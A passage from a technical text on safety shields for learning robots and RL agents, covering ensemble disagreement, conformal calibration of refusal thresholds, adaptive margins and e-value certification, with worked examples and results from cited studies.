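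In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) report a related problem with the type of world model that Seo and colleagues use. They trained it on four simulated control tasks and let it predict 50 steps ahead from familiar and unfamiliar states. An ordinary model of a robot's joint positions and speeds became unstable when started from an unfamiliar state, and its disagreement grew with its error. The image-based world models instead tended to drift back to familiar codes, and their disagreement then fell even though their predictions no longer matched the real system. The researchers describe their evidence for the drift itself as qualitative.

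Berger and colleagues name the shield by Seo and colleagues among the methods that rely on ensemble disagreement to reflect long-term error. That shield is partly protected if the disagreement later fades, because its safety value keeps the lowest score along a path. If the disagreement exceeds the threshold at the moment of the jump, the path still counts as unsafe even if the ensemble later agrees. But if the disagreement stays just below the threshold while the prediction drifts, the shield will treat the rest of the path as safe.

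### Unfamiliar is not the same as unsafe

A disagreement threshold can block harmless actions because nobody has recorded them. In Seo and colleagues' car task, everything outside a square around the obstacle was safe but missing from the data, so the penalty would have discouraged the car from driving away from danger. Seo and colleagues tracked the car's true position during training and switched the penalty off outside the square. A designer with only camera images may not be able to do that.

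They argue that the shield should block unfamiliar actions because unreliable predictions tend to be too optimistic. The shield's backup policy also learns inside the world model by looking for actions with the best predicted outcomes, so it can favor escapes that the model wrongly predicts will work. In the block task, they tested an agent that had learned by imitating 200 safe runs. It failed in 44% of attempts without a shield, 51% with a shield that used only known failures, and 15% with the uncertainty-aware shield.

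Most of the prevented failures, however, became unfinished tasks. The share of unfinished tasks rose from 4% to 28%, while successes rose only from 52% to 57%. This is a good trade if a failure injures someone and an unfinished task wastes a few minutes, but a poor one if either just means starting again.

Treating everything unfamiliar as unsafe also does not replace data on failures. The researchers trained one shield only on successful runs, so it could recognise failures only by their unfamiliarity. With this shield, the original agent still failed in 28% of attempts at the block task, compared with 20% when the shield had learned from both successes and failures.

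More data from harmless situations can reduce unnecessary refusals, because the ensemble members will then usually agree in those situations. Where the designer has independent evidence that a region is safe, exempting it takes less work than collecting more data. For example, a robot on the dock that is three metres from the drop and can move at most half a metre per step doesn't need a learned model to show that its next step is safe, as long as it can still brake in time afterwards.

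## Calibrating the refusal threshold on held-out outcomes

An ensemble's disagreement can rank predictions well and still be far too small, as it was for the four-legged robot. Conformal calibration can still use this disagreement as a score because it uses only the order of the scores. The miss rate α is again the share of unsafe actions that the shield is allowed to accept.

### From unsafe examples to a threshold

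The designer needs a danger score, a number that the shield computes for each proposed action and that should be higher for more dangerous ones. It could be a predicted probability of falling, an ensemble's disagreement, or a safety value with its sign reversed. The procedure has five steps:

1. Fix the score, including every network and setting behind it.
2. Collect n unsafe actions that played no part in step 1. An action is unsafe if the system fails during it or if the backup policy can't prevent a failure afterwards.
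3. Compute the danger score of each action and sort the scores from lowest to highest.
4. Multiply α by n + 1, round down to a whole number k, and take the k-th lowest score as the threshold.
5. During operation, refuse every action that scores at or above the threshold.

Suppose the dock designer has 199 unsafe actions and wants a miss rate of at most 5%. Then k = 0.05 × 200 = 10, so the threshold is the tenth-lowest score. If that score is 0.26, the threshold is 0.26.

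The proof assumes only exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the old and new cases is equally likely. Independent draws from the same distribution satisfy this. When a new unsafe action is added to the 199 old ones, its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 200. The shield accepts the action only if its score is below the tenth-lowest old score, which puts it among the ten lowest of all 200. The chance of that is 10/200, or 5%, and ties can only lower it.

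The argument fails if the designer tunes the score on the same 199 actions. Those actions would then tend to get higher danger scores than new ones of the same kind, and the threshold would be too high.

Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, calibrated two shields this way on a real robot arm that tilts an opaque bottle, which may be empty or full of rice. The danger score was the highest spill probability that a world model predicted for the next few moves. With 50 recorded spills and α = 12%, k is 6, so the threshold was the sixth-lowest score. This was 0.02 for a model that used only a camera and 0.24 for one that also had a touch sensor. In 50 new attempts with a full bottle, each shield let 7 spills through (14%), which is close to the 12% target given so few attempts.

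### Finding enough unsafe examples

The rule requires k to be at least 1, so n must be at least 1/α − 1. A miss rate of 5% requires 19 unsafe examples, 1% requires 99, and 0.1% requires 999. With exactly 999, the threshold is the lowest score among them, so a single harmless action mislabelled as unsafe could make the shield refuse almost everything. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, found that about 1.5 times the minimum, or about 30 examples for a miss rate of 5%, is usually enough to keep false alarms low.

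With too few unsafe examples, a shield has to refuse nearly everything to be safe. Luo and colleagues prove that a method that uses only the ranks of n unsafe examples must refuse at least a share 1 − (n + 1)α of safe actions, where α is the allowed miss rate. With 99 examples and an allowed miss rate of 0.1%, such a method blocks at least 90% of safe actions.

Nobody should drive a robot off a dock 999 times, so the examples have to come from somewhere less harmful:

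- A simulator can produce any number of failures, but the guarantee then applies to the simulator's unsafe actions. It carries over to the robot only if the real ones receive similar scores.
- A harmless substitute keeps the real robot and the real sensors. The dock designer can mark the drop with tape on an ordinary floor, and Kim and colleagues spilled rice.
- Logs of past operation contain real failures and near misses, though usually few, and often from an older version of the system.
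- A person can stop each run before any damage occurs. The threshold then reflects that person's caution, since it limits how often the shield misses cases the person would have stopped.

Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, applied the last method to simulated flights of a small drone that had to pass through a gate. One person watched 200 flights and stopped the 45 that seemed likely to miss it. Their score is the distance from the current state to the nearest recorded unsafe state, which lets them use the same examples for both the score and the threshold. They measure the distance from each unsafe state to its nearest neighbour among the others and use one of these distances as a radius. With 25 examples and α = 20%, they use the 21st smallest. The shield then flags any state within that radius of a recorded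 unsafe state. A variant whose score also uses the distance to the nearest safe state produced fewer false alarms.

The designer may deliberately provoke unsafe actions, because the safe ones don't affect the threshold. Luo and colleagues confirmed this on driving data by changing the share of unsafe cases. But the mix of unsafe actions does matter. If a tenth of the unsafe actions in operation are of a kind absent from the calibration data, and the shield misses all of them, the miss rate rises from 5% to 0.9 × 5% + 10%, or 14.5%.

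### Correcting a safety value for optimism

If the shield uses a safety value, the designer can check that value without collecting failures. The designer runs the backup from each of n recorded states, usually in a simulator, and compares the predicted value with the value the backup achieves.

Only over-estimates are dangerous, so the error score is

score = max(0, predicted value − achieved value).

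The designer sorts these scores from lowest to highest, takes the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, and subtracts it from every later prediction. With n = 199 and α = 5%, this is the 190th score, or the tenth-largest over-estimate. If the value is the robot's smallest distance to the drop and the tenth-largest over-estimate is 12 cm, the shield accepts an action only when the predicted distance is more than 12 cm.

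Counting errors in both directions would enlarge the margin without improving safety. If the errors follow a normal distribution with mean zero and a standard deviation of 6 cm, the one-sided correction is about 10 cm and the two-sided correction is about 12 cm. The difference is much larger for a model that usually underestimates safety.

Here α is instead the allowed share of all predictions that remain too optimistic after the correction. Suppose the agent proposes 1,000 actions, of which 20 are unsafe. With α at 5%, the corrected predictions may still be too optimistic for 50 of the 1,000 actions, which could include all 20 unsafe ones. A threshold calibrated on unsafe actions at 5% lets through one of the 20 on average. Data for the one-sided method is easier to collect, but a designer who needs to catch most of the unsafe actions should calibrate on unsafe actions.

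### A test with an overtaking car

Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*, applied the one-sided method to a simulated car that must overtake a slower one without hitting an oncoming car or leaving the road. They trained five models, each consisting of a safety value and a backup policy, from different random starting weights. They calibrated each model on 10,000 states, each from a different run, and allowed 6% of predictions to be too optimistic. The table shows the results of 50 test runs per shield. The highest possible safety value is 10, and every run without a violation reached the end of the road.

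| Shield | Amount subtracted | Runs with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 46% |
| Model 1 | 1.61 | 8% |
| Model 2 | 2.37 | 22% |
| Model 3 | 0.87 | 2% |
| Model 4 | 1.04 | 4% |
| Model 5 | 1.16 | 6% |
| Ensemble, choosing a backup at every step | set for each model | 4% |
| Ensemble, keeping one backup until the danger passes | set for each model | 6% |

The models with larger margins had more violations. A large correction means the model often overestimates what its backup can achieve, and a larger margin doesn't improve the backup. Tabbara and colleagues add that with a large margin, the backup takes control far from any danger, in states unlike those it trained on. A designer with several models on the same scale can choose between them by the size of their corrections before any test drive.

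The ensemble did about as well as its good members and better than their average, even though it included model 2. With 50 runs, the difference between 2% and 4% is a single violation, so the test can't show whether the ensemble is better or worse than the best single model. Its main advantage is that the designer doesn't have to know which model is bad.

The ensemble is also permissive, because it lets the ordinary controller continue if any one of the five models' corrected values is positive. Each model's correction can fail in 6% of cases, so by the union bound the chance that at least one of the five fails can be as high as 30%. Calibrating the models separately therefore doesn't give the ensemble a 6% guarantee.

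Tabbara and colleagues acknowledge that even the single-model guarantee may not hold. They collected the calibration states with a shield that switched to the backup when the uncorrected value reached zero. The calibrated shield switches earlier, so it visits different states. Lowering α should have reduced violations steadily, but it didn't. They attribute this to the small number of runs and the change in states.

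Their remedy is a second stage, in which they run the finished shield from N new starting states and count the runs with a failure, F. On average over such tests, a further run is safe with a probability of at least (N − F)/(N + 1). For a guarantee with a stated confidence, their formula gives the same limits as the Clopper-Pearson interval. For example, 299 runs without a failure show with 95% confidence that at most 1% of runs fail. The ensemble had two violations in 50 runs, which lowers the limit only to about 12%. The guarantee covers whole runs, and the earlier shift doesn't affect it because the final shield produced the data. It no longer holds if the designer changes the threshold afterwards.

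### How far a 5% miss rate extends

The 5% miss rate is only an average over calibration sets. With 199 independent unsafe actions, the realised miss rate follows a beta distribution with a mean of 5% and a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points. It is above 5% for 46% of calibration sets and above about 7.8% for one in 20. If a company installs the same threshold in 1,000 robots, they all have the same realised miss rate, whether it is above or below 5%.

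Choosing a smaller k gives a guarantee that holds with high probability rather than only on average. With 199 independent examples, taking the fifth-lowest score instead of the tenth gives 97% confidence that the realised miss rate is at most 5%. The table shows the smallest number of unsafe examples needed for each kind of guarantee.

| Miss rate | On average | With 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
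| 10% | 9 | 29 |
| 5% | 19 | 59 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 |

Adding a confidence level to the guarantee takes about three times as many examples. Luo and colleagues require many more, with the number growing as 1/α² instead of 1/α, because they use Hoeffding's inequality. As with transition counts, that inequality is loose for rare events. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) also uses it, and lowers α by √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ) before calibrating. With α = 5% and δ = 5%, this formula needs at least 600 examples. With n = 199, it would subtract 8.7 percentage points and make α negative.

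Mootz and colleagues found that a calibrated filter can miss one kind of hazard much more often than others. Their filter was for a ball in a maze with a movable block that only the camera could detect. They calibrated it on one unsafe action from each of 598 recorded runs and set α to 2%, which made the 11th-lowest score the threshold. On new data, the filter accepted 1.8% of all unsafe actions but 15.3% of those that were unsafe because of the block, since the world model's latent didn't record where the block was.

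With enough examples of each kind of hazard, a designer can calibrate a separate threshold for each. If the shield can't identify the kind of hazard, it has to use the lowest of these thresholds everywhere. The guarantee still holds only on average within each kind, not for any individual state.

The guarantee so far also covers only one decision, so the risk adds up over a run, as it did over the robot's five drives along the edge. A learning agent can make this worse because it repeats rewarded actions, including unsafe ones that the shield missed.

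To cover a whole run, the designer must count each run as one example. Feldman and colleagues stop every recorded run at its first unsafe state and calibrate on that state. If a new run becomes unsafe, the probability that the shield raises no alert is then at most α. If 52% of runs would crash without a shield and α is 10%, at most 5.2% of runs crash without an alert. An alert at the first unsafe state may come too late for the backup, so whoever labels the runs should mark a state a few steps earlier. Seo and colleagues also calibrate on whole runs, and they describe the result as an assurance about one component, the detection of unfamiliar predictions, not the whole system.

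### When the shield changes the data

Once the shield changes where the agent goes, unsafe actions, like prediction errors, may no longer resemble the recorded ones. *Adaptive Safety Filtering for Frozen ACC Policies via Conformal Residual Calibration* (2026), a paper on cruise control, notes that using a calibrated value to change the filter also changes the distribution of episodes, so the designer needs a fresh calibration or another bound.

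Feldman and colleagues show how much a drone's crash rate can depend on how it uses a calibrated region of suspected unsafe states. Their simulated drone crashed in 52% of flights among obstacles that its planner didn't know about. They used 25 crashes to calibrate the region at α = 10%, then compared ways of using it in 50 flights each. The drone crashed in 14% of flights when it switched to a backup as soon as its plan entered the region, and in 32% when its planner had to treat the region as an obstacle.

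The planner that avoided the region could only make mistakes outside it, where the calibration gave no guarantee, and its crashes clustered at the corners of the obstacles. With the backup, the original planner flew the drone until the first alert, so the states up to that point still matched the calibration data. A designer who wants to keep the guarantee should therefore let the agent act unchanged until the shield first refuses an action. After that, safety depends on the backup, which the calibration doesn't cover.

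An agent that keeps learning under the shield changes even when no alert is raised. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) points out that a threshold calibrated under one policy isn't directly valid for the next, and adds an offset for the change. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues work this out for a car that plans around a pedestrian who reacts to it. They start with a buffer large enough for any permitted plan, for example 2 m, run the resulting plan many times, and calibrate a new distance from how far the pedestrian strays from the predicted path. Before they change the plan, they compute how much the change could alter the pedestrian's path and add that to the calibrated distance. If the calibrated distance is 1.2 m and the new plan could move the pedestrian by up to 0.3 m more, the next buffer is 1.5 m. The computation requires assuming limits on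 how strongly the pedestrian reacts, the kind of assumption that conformal calibration otherwise avoids.

Another approach is to reweight the old data. If wet floors account for 10% of the unsafe actions in the calibration data but 30% in operation, each wet example should count three times and each dry one about 0.78 times. According to *Conformal Policy Control* (2026), estimating these weights is the main practical obstacle, especially for high-dimensional data such as camera images. A designer can also keep adjusting the threshold during operation, as Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026) do in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, but the guarantee then covers only the long-run average.

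### Compared with intervals and error bounds

Conformal calibration requires less from the designer than the other methods. The designer needs only unsafe examples that resemble those in operation, not a list of possible transitions, a bound on the prediction error or a correct probability distribution.

This guarantee holds only on average, so it is weaker than the other two, which cover every action as long as the intervals or the error bound are correct. A 5% miss rate is far too high for a robot beside a real drop if unsafe proposals are common. It may be acceptable if the agent rarely proposes unsafe actions, because the risk per decision is the miss rate times the share of proposals that are unsafe. If one proposal in 1,000 is unsafe, a shield with a 5% miss rate accepts an unsafe action about once in 20,000 decisions.

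Calibration also doesn't control how many safe actions the shield refuses. Luo and colleagues showed this with a robot gripper and a model that predicted whether each grasp would succeed. At a miss rate of 5%, the system raised false alarms for 11% of good grasps. At a miss rate of 10%, it did so for 4%. When they replaced the model's prediction with a random number, the miss rate stayed within its limit, but the system raised false alarms for 90% to 95% of good grasps. Kim and colleagues' two shields let equally many spills through, but the camera-only shield allowed 18% of harmless pours, while the other allowed 60%.

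These refusals occur because some safe and unsafe actions have similar scores. More calibration data only makes the threshold more precise, so it won't remove them, whereas extra runs can remove refusals when the shield uses probability intervals. To reduce these refusals without accepting more unsafe actions, the designer needs a better score, which may require a better model or another sensor.

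## Changing the margin as data arrive

So far, the designer has set each margin before the robot starts work. Each step the robot then takes adds data, which may justify a smaller margin or show that a larger one is necessary. But the shield limits where the robot can go, and therefore which data it can collect.

### The exploration trap

On the dock, the pessimistic shield blocked driving forward because the risk, estimated from 37 falls in 185 runs, was between 10% and 30%, and the upper end exceeded the 20% limit. If the true risk is 12%, the shield is blocking an acceptable action. It will block it permanently, because the robot never drives forward again and so collects no new data to narrow the interval.

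Brorholt and colleagues encountered this problem in practice. A pessimistic shield also blocks actions with very little data, so it can close off large parts of the environment that are safe.

To get out of the trap, the robot has to resume driving forward. It needs about 416 more runs before the upper end of the interval drops to 20%, and it falls in about 50 of them. An optimistic shield allows these runs from the start. But if the true risk is 28%, detecting that takes just as many runs, and the robot falls in about 116 of them.

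The trap doesn't arise if the designer can put a simulator into any state and try every action there, as Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues do. Brorholt and colleagues study the harder case, in which the agent always starts from the same state and every violation along the way counts.

### Learning, re-estimating and re-shielding

Their method combines the agent's training with the construction of the shield. The designer knows which transitions exist but not their probabilities. The loop works as follows:

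1. Estimate the transition probabilities from the counts so far, which are all zero at the start.
2. Build a shield from the estimate.
3. Let the agent train for 1,000 episodes. In 95% of steps it takes the best action that the shield allows. In the other 5% it picks at random from all actions, including those that the shield would block.
4. Add the new transitions to the counts and return to step 1.

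The random actions let the robot escape the trap. On the dock, where an edge cell offers two actions, the robot would drive forward on 2.5% of its visits, so collecting the 416 runs would take about 16,600 visits to the cell. The robot would still fall about 50 times, but over a longer period.

Brorholt and colleagues compare three estimators for step 1. The first, MAP, gives a single number for each probability. It adds a fixed number of imaginary observations of each outcome, nine in the experiments, so its estimates start out equal for all outcomes. The second, PAC, puts a Hoeffding interval around the estimate and is the only one with a statistical guarantee for a finite amount of data.

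The third, called linearly updating intervals or LUI, is the default. It starts with a wide interval, which it weights as 10 earlier observations if the new data agree with the interval and as 5 if they conflict with it, so conflicting data have more influence. If the starting interval runs from almost 0 to 100% and the data agree with it, the width after N observations is about 10/(10 + N).

Suppose an action can only succeed or fail, and it never fails. With a risk limit of 5%, it passes after 162 runs under MAP and 190 under LUI. Under PAC, it needs about 1,980 runs if each interval has an error probability of 0.0001.

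LUI adapts quickly because its intervals shrink in proportion to 1/N, but the random error of a frequency shrinks only in proportion to 1/√N. After 1,000 runs with 500 failures, the LUI interval runs from 49.5% to 50.5%. If the true probability is 50%, an interval this narrow contains it only about 27% of the time. The confidence error of a LUI margin is unknown. PAC has a known confidence error, δ, but it applies to a single estimate, so a designer who rebuilds the shield ten times has to divide δ by ten to cover all the rebuilt shields.

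*PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) is an alternative for designers who don't have a list of transitions. It shields the agent with a learned estimate of future cost, and bounds the expected cost during training in terms of that estimate's accuracy.

### What the loop achieved in five environments

Brorholt and colleagues tested 21 configurations with 100 training runs each. Unless stated otherwise, the shield was pessimistic, used LUI, had a risk limit of 5% and looked 100 steps ahead. The five environments were:

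- aircraft, in which a plane has to avoid another that changes altitude at random
- antlion, in which an ant has to walk around a predator and may slip towards it
- sinkholes, a grid with several goals and several holes
- crossroads, in which the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding but riskier one
- gravity, in which a spacecraft-like agent collects checkpoints near a gravity well

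In most of these environments, the adaptive shield led to about as many violations during training as a shield built on the true probabilities. The first update changed the shield the most, and in three environments it temporarily lowered the agent's reward because the agent had learned under a very different shield.

A pessimistic shield did not always produce the safer policy. In the aircraft environment, the final policy learned with a pessimistic shield was unsafe in 8.3% of episodes. The agent found a mediocre route early and used it often, which narrowed the route's intervals and made it look safer than the alternatives. The shield kept the agent on this route, even though a safer one may have existed among the states it had rarely visited. Optimistic shields let the agent try those states until the data suggested they were unsafe.

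The researchers also tried restricting random actions to those the shield allowed. The agent then stopped exploring once the shield had found an acceptable route. In some environments the first route was good enough, but in antlion and gravity the agent missed better ones. A designer who can't accept random unshielded actions on real hardware has to get the data those actions would provide elsewhere, such as from a simulator or supervised tests. For future work, Brorholt and colleagues suggest starting with an optimistic shield and tightening it gradually, and directing exploration towards actions with little data.

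The next table shows how the interval between updates affected the final policy. Each cell gives the average reward, followed by the share of unsafe episodes.

| Episodes between updates | Aircraft | Antlion | Sinkholes | Gravity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 14.9 (12.9%) | −10.7 (9.7%) | 78.7 (5.4%) | −2.3 (0.0%) |
| 500 | 15.0 (10.5%) | −10.5 (11.0%) | 84.8 (4.1%) | 3.0 (1.9%) |
| 1,000 | 14.9 (8.3%) | 5.3 (4.5%) | 57.1 (3.6%) | 8.3 (3.9%) |
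| 1,500 | 14.8 (7.8%) | 6.2 (3.7%) | 54.4 (3.6%) | 11.0 (3.5%) |
| 2,000 | 14.7 (7.0%) | 6.1 (4.0%) | 57.9 (3.6%) | 12.9 (8.2%) |

More frequent updates did not consistently improve the shield. In aircraft and antlion they made the final policy less safe, possibly because a shield built on very few episodes directs the agent to whatever those episodes happened to cover. In sinkholes they raised the reward, and in gravity they made the agent safer but left it with almost no reward. In crossroads the results were the same at every setting. Because the best interval depends on the task, a designer has to test several.

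The lookahead, which is the number of steps over which the shield adds up risk, had a much larger effect.

| Steps ahead | Crossroads | Gravity |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 9.57 (40.1%) | 24.6 (47.1%) |
| 25 | 9.57 (40.1%) | 22.2 (21.5%) |
| 75 | 9.57 (40.1%) | 13.6 (6.9%) |
| 100 | 5.12 (0.0%) | 8.3 (4.0%) |
| 200 | 5.12 (0.0%) | 1.2 (1.5%) |

Crossroads, a task designed to illustrate deferred risk, has two roads, each 100 steps long. With a lookahead of up to 75 steps, the shield let the agent take the rewarding road, and 40.1% of episodes ended unsafely. From 100 steps on, the agent took the safe road and earned a reward of 5.12 instead of 9.57. More data would not have helped the shorter lookaheads, because they leave out part of the road. The lookahead should therefore cover the whole task or at least reach a point where the agent is out of danger. In the gravity task, however, extending the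 lookahead from 100 to 200 steps cut the share of unsafe episodes by only 2.5 percentage points and removed most of the remaining reward.

### Adjusting the margin after each error

Brorholt and colleagues assume that the environment stays the same. Adaptive conformal inference drops this assumption. It changes the margin after every prediction, according to whether the last margin was large enough. The rule is

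αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + λ (α − errₜ).

Here α is the share of predictions that may prove too optimistic in the long run, and αₜ is the working value at step t. errₜ is 1 if the real outcome was worse than the prediction minus the margin, and 0 otherwise. The learning rate λ controls how strongly the algorithm reacts to errₜ. The algorithm sets the margin from past over-estimates, as in the one-sided calibration of a safety value, but uses αₜ instead of α, so a smaller αₜ gives a larger margin.

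Suppose the dock robot has recorded 99 over-estimates of its distance to the drop, evenly spaced from 0.1 to 9.9 cm. The designer chooses α = 20% and λ = 0.05 and starts with α₁ = 0.20. The first margin is the 80th smallest over-estimate (0.80 × 100 = 80), or 8.0 cm.

| Step | αₜ | Margin | New over-estimate | Error | Next αₜ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 8.0 cm | 9.0 cm | yes | 0.20 + 0.05 × (0.2 − 1) = 0.16 |
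| 2 | 0.16 | 8.5 cm | 9.5 cm | yes | 0.16 + 0.05 × (0.2 − 1) = 0.12 |
| 3 | 0.12 | 9.0 cm | 2.0 cm | no | 0.12 + 0.05 × (0.2 − 0) = 0.13 |

The margin for the fourth step is 8.9 cm. An error lowers αₜ by 0.04 and a correct step raises it by 0.01, so the changes cancel when one step in five is an error. The long-run share of errors therefore approaches 20% whatever the environment does. With these settings, by the standard bound, the share after T steps is within 17/T of the target, which is 17 percentage points after 100 steps and 1.7 after 1,000.

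Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai use this rule in a shield for agents that work from camera images. A learned function gives each proposed action a safety value. One step later, the algorithm computes a target from the state that the agent has reached and records by how much the first value was too high. The ordinary controller keeps control only if the safety value of its next action is at least

margin + γε + (1 − γ) l,

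where l measures how far the agent currently is from failure, ε is a small required safety value and γ is a discount factor, 0.98 in the experiments. Otherwise a learned backup policy takes over. With ε = 0.1, l = 5 and a margin of 0.8, the threshold is about 1.0. The fixed threshold that the researchers used for comparison stayed at 0.1.

They first tested a simulated car that had to reach a goal five times while avoiding two obstacles. They learned the function from data with constant speed and exact steering, then added random disturbances to one or both during the test. The table gives averages over 16 runs of roughly 600 steps each, with α = 20%. A step counts as unsafe if the learned safety value was too low.

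| Disturbance | Unsafe steps, no shield | Unsafe steps, fixed threshold | Unsafe steps, adaptive | Backup steps, fixed threshold | Backup steps, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.0 | 1.2 | 0.0 | 10.2 | 22.3 |
| Speed | 15.2 | 3.8 | 2.0 | 13.9 | 22.2 |
| Steering | 19.9 | 4.8 | 1.7 | 18.4 | 25.7 |
| Both | 17.8 | 3.4 | 2.4 | 18.2 | 25.7 |

The adaptive shield had fewer unsafe steps in every row, and all cars still reached the goal. But its backup policy took over more often, so part of the gain may come from a stricter threshold. The experiment didn't include a fixed threshold with the same number of interventions, which would have separated the effect of adapting the threshold from the effect of making it stricter.

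In CarGoal, a harder benchmark, a car collects goals among fixed and movable obstacles. The researchers ran each setting 25 times for 1,000 steps.

| Shield | Unsafe steps | Backup steps | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 287.2 | – | 5.92 |
| Fixed threshold | 140.1 | 435.0 | 1.16 |
| Adaptive, α = 0.5 | 54.1 | 438.3 | 0.96 |
| Adaptive, α = 0.4 | 44.0 | 415.8 | 1.32 |
| Adaptive, α = 0.3 | 40.2 | 420.1 | 0.92 |
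| Adaptive, α = 0.2 | 36.0 | 424.4 | 1.20 |
| Adaptive, α = 0.1 | 19.9 | 463.4 | 0.80 |

This is better evidence for adaptation, because at most of the adaptive settings the backup policy was in control about as often as with the fixed threshold, but the car had less than half as many unsafe steps. Most of the loss in goals came from having a shield at all, since even the fixed threshold cut the goals from 5.92 to 1.16. The differences between the adaptive settings follow no clear order.

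The guarantee is much weaker than these results. It ensures only that, in the long run, the ordinary controller's actions bring the learned safety value below ε in at most a share α of steps. At α = 0.5, that would allow 500 such steps in 1,000. The guarantee also permits early failures, which Huriot and colleagues describe as the feedback that makes the shield stricter. But if a robot falls off a dock, its run ends, and there are no later steps to offset the failure in the average.

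The guarantee also concerns the learned safety value, not actual safety. The algorithm checks each prediction against a target that depends on the same learned function one step later. If the function misses an obstacle at both steps, the prediction and target agree, the algorithm records no error, and the margin can shrink.

The margin can also respond too slowly after a long calm period. Suppose the function never over-estimates safety in the first 1,000 steps. With the settings above, αₜ rises from 0.2 to 10.2 and the margin is zero. If the floor then becomes slippery and every prediction is too optimistic, the margin stays at zero for 250 steps. The average error rate is still on target, at 250 errors in 1,250 steps, or 20%. A designer can cap αₜ at 1, which shortens this delay to 25 steps and keeps the upper limit on the long-run error rate.

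### Certifying a smaller margin with e-values

A designer who wants a guarantee for each step, not just for the average, could wait to shrink the margin until there is enough data to show that a smaller one is enough. The error rate of an ordinary confidence interval applies to one check on a sample whose size the designer fixed in advance. It doesn't cover recomputing the interval every day and shrinking the margin as soon as the interval supports a smaller one. By the union bound, ten checks at 5% each can have a total error of up to 50%.

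Trakas and colleagues solve this with e-values, which measure evidence in a way that stays valid however often the designer looks at it. An e-value works like the winnings from a series of bets. The designer bets against the hypothesis that a candidate margin is too small, meaning that at every step the barrier loss (the shortfall of the real h from the predicted one) exceeds it with a probability of at least α. The bets start with a capital of 1, and after each step the designer multiplies the capital by

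1 + s (α − Z),

where Z is 1 if the loss exceeded the margin and 0 if it didn't, and s is the size of the bet. If the hypothesis is true, the capital does not grow on average, and the probability that it ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. When it does reach 1/δ, the designer can therefore reject the hypothesis and certify the margin.

In their example, α is 10%, δ is 5% and s is 0.5. Each step without an exceedance multiplies the capital by 1.05, and each exceedance multiplies it by 0.55. Since 1.05⁶² is just over 20, the designer can certify the margin after 62 steps without an exceedance. An exceedance sets the test back by about 12 such steps.

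Larger bets increase the capital faster while there are no exceedances, but they lose more of it at each exceedance. With the largest permitted bet, s = 1/(1 − α), 29 steps without an exceedance are enough, the same number that a single check at a fixed sample size requires. But a single exceedance then permanently reduces the capital to zero. Trakas and colleagues therefore divide the capital among several bet sizes.

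The designer can test a list of candidate margins at once. A loss that exceeds a large margin also exceeds every smaller one, so the evidence for a larger margin is always at least as strong as the evidence for a smaller one. Because of this ordering, one δ covers the whole list, and the designer doesn't have to divide it among the candidates.

A certificate is only about the past. It shows that the exceedance risk was below α at some step during the test, without showing which step, and the risk may have risen since. To use the margin now, the designer needs two further assumptions:

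- There is a known, large margin that always covers the loss and always leaves the shield a permitted action. The robot starts with this margin and returns to it whenever no smaller one qualifies.
- There is a known limit on how much the exceedance risk can have risen since the test. It depends on how far the current state and action are from those in the test, and on how much the disturbances can have changed.

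The shield uses a certified margin only if α plus this possible increase stays within a final limit α₀. With α = 25% and α₀ = 30%, for example, the increase may be at most 5 percentage points. Under these assumptions, with probability at least 1 − δ, the exceedance risk stays within α₀ at every step of the run. New tests start at regular intervals so that certificates don't become outdated. The tests share δ, and the first gets about half of it, so later tests need more evidence.

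Trakas and colleagues ran 200 simulations per method of a robot in a maze of walls and cones, with α₀ = 30%, α = 25% and δ = 20%. The table shows the average margin as a share of the largest margin, how often the robot broke the barrier condition, and in how many runs the exceedance risk rose above 30% at least once.

| Method | Average margin | Steps that broke the condition | Runs above the risk limit |
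|---|---|---|---|
| Largest margin throughout | 100% | 0.0% | 0% |
| E-values, loose limit on risk increase | 97% | 0.1% | 0% |
| E-values, tight limit on risk increase | 52% | 7.4% | 0% |
| Quantile tracking | 50% | 8.0% | 65.5% |
| Adaptive conformal inference | 22% | 15.8% | 99.5% |

Quantile tracking also controls only the long-run average. It used almost the same margin as the tight version of the e-value method, and the robot finished in almost the same time (51.2 and 51.3 seconds, versus 54.4 with the largest margin). But in about two thirds of runs, its exceedance risk was too high at some point. Adaptive conformal inference met its long-run target but still exceeded the limit at least once in nearly every run.

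The two e-value rows come from the same test and differ only in what the designer knew about the limit on how fast the risk could rise. With the loose limit, the robot could hardly use its certificates, and the margin shrank by 3%. With the tight limit, the margin shrank by 48%. Learning how conditions can change may help more than collecting data from additional steps. The researchers set these limits from the simulation's known geometry and range of disturbances, but on a real dock the designer would have to justify them as another assumption.

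A risk limit of 30% per step is also far too high for a real drop. Breaking the barrier condition only means that the robot approached the drop faster than allowed, and it may still be on the floor. But each exceedance is a possible fall, so the bound for a whole run has to include them all. After ten steps with a certified margin, that bound is already above 97%. To bound the risk over 1,000 steps at about 1%, α₀ would have to be about 0.001%. Even with the largest bets and δ = 5%, certifying a margin at that level takes about 300,000 steps without an exceedance.

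### When the dynamics change

Widening the margin is a cruder response to a changed environment than updating the model. If the dock ices over and the braking distance doubles, a shield that keeps the old model needs a margin as large as the added distance. A shield that updates its model can predict the new distance and needs a margin only for the remaining error.

Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025) build a shield of the second kind in *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*. Before deployment, they train a set of basis functions on 1,000 episodes with different values of friction, mass and similar properties. The model predicts the next state as a weighted sum of these functions. During operation, a least-squares fit to recent transitions sets the weights, so the model can adapt to a slippery floor without retraining.

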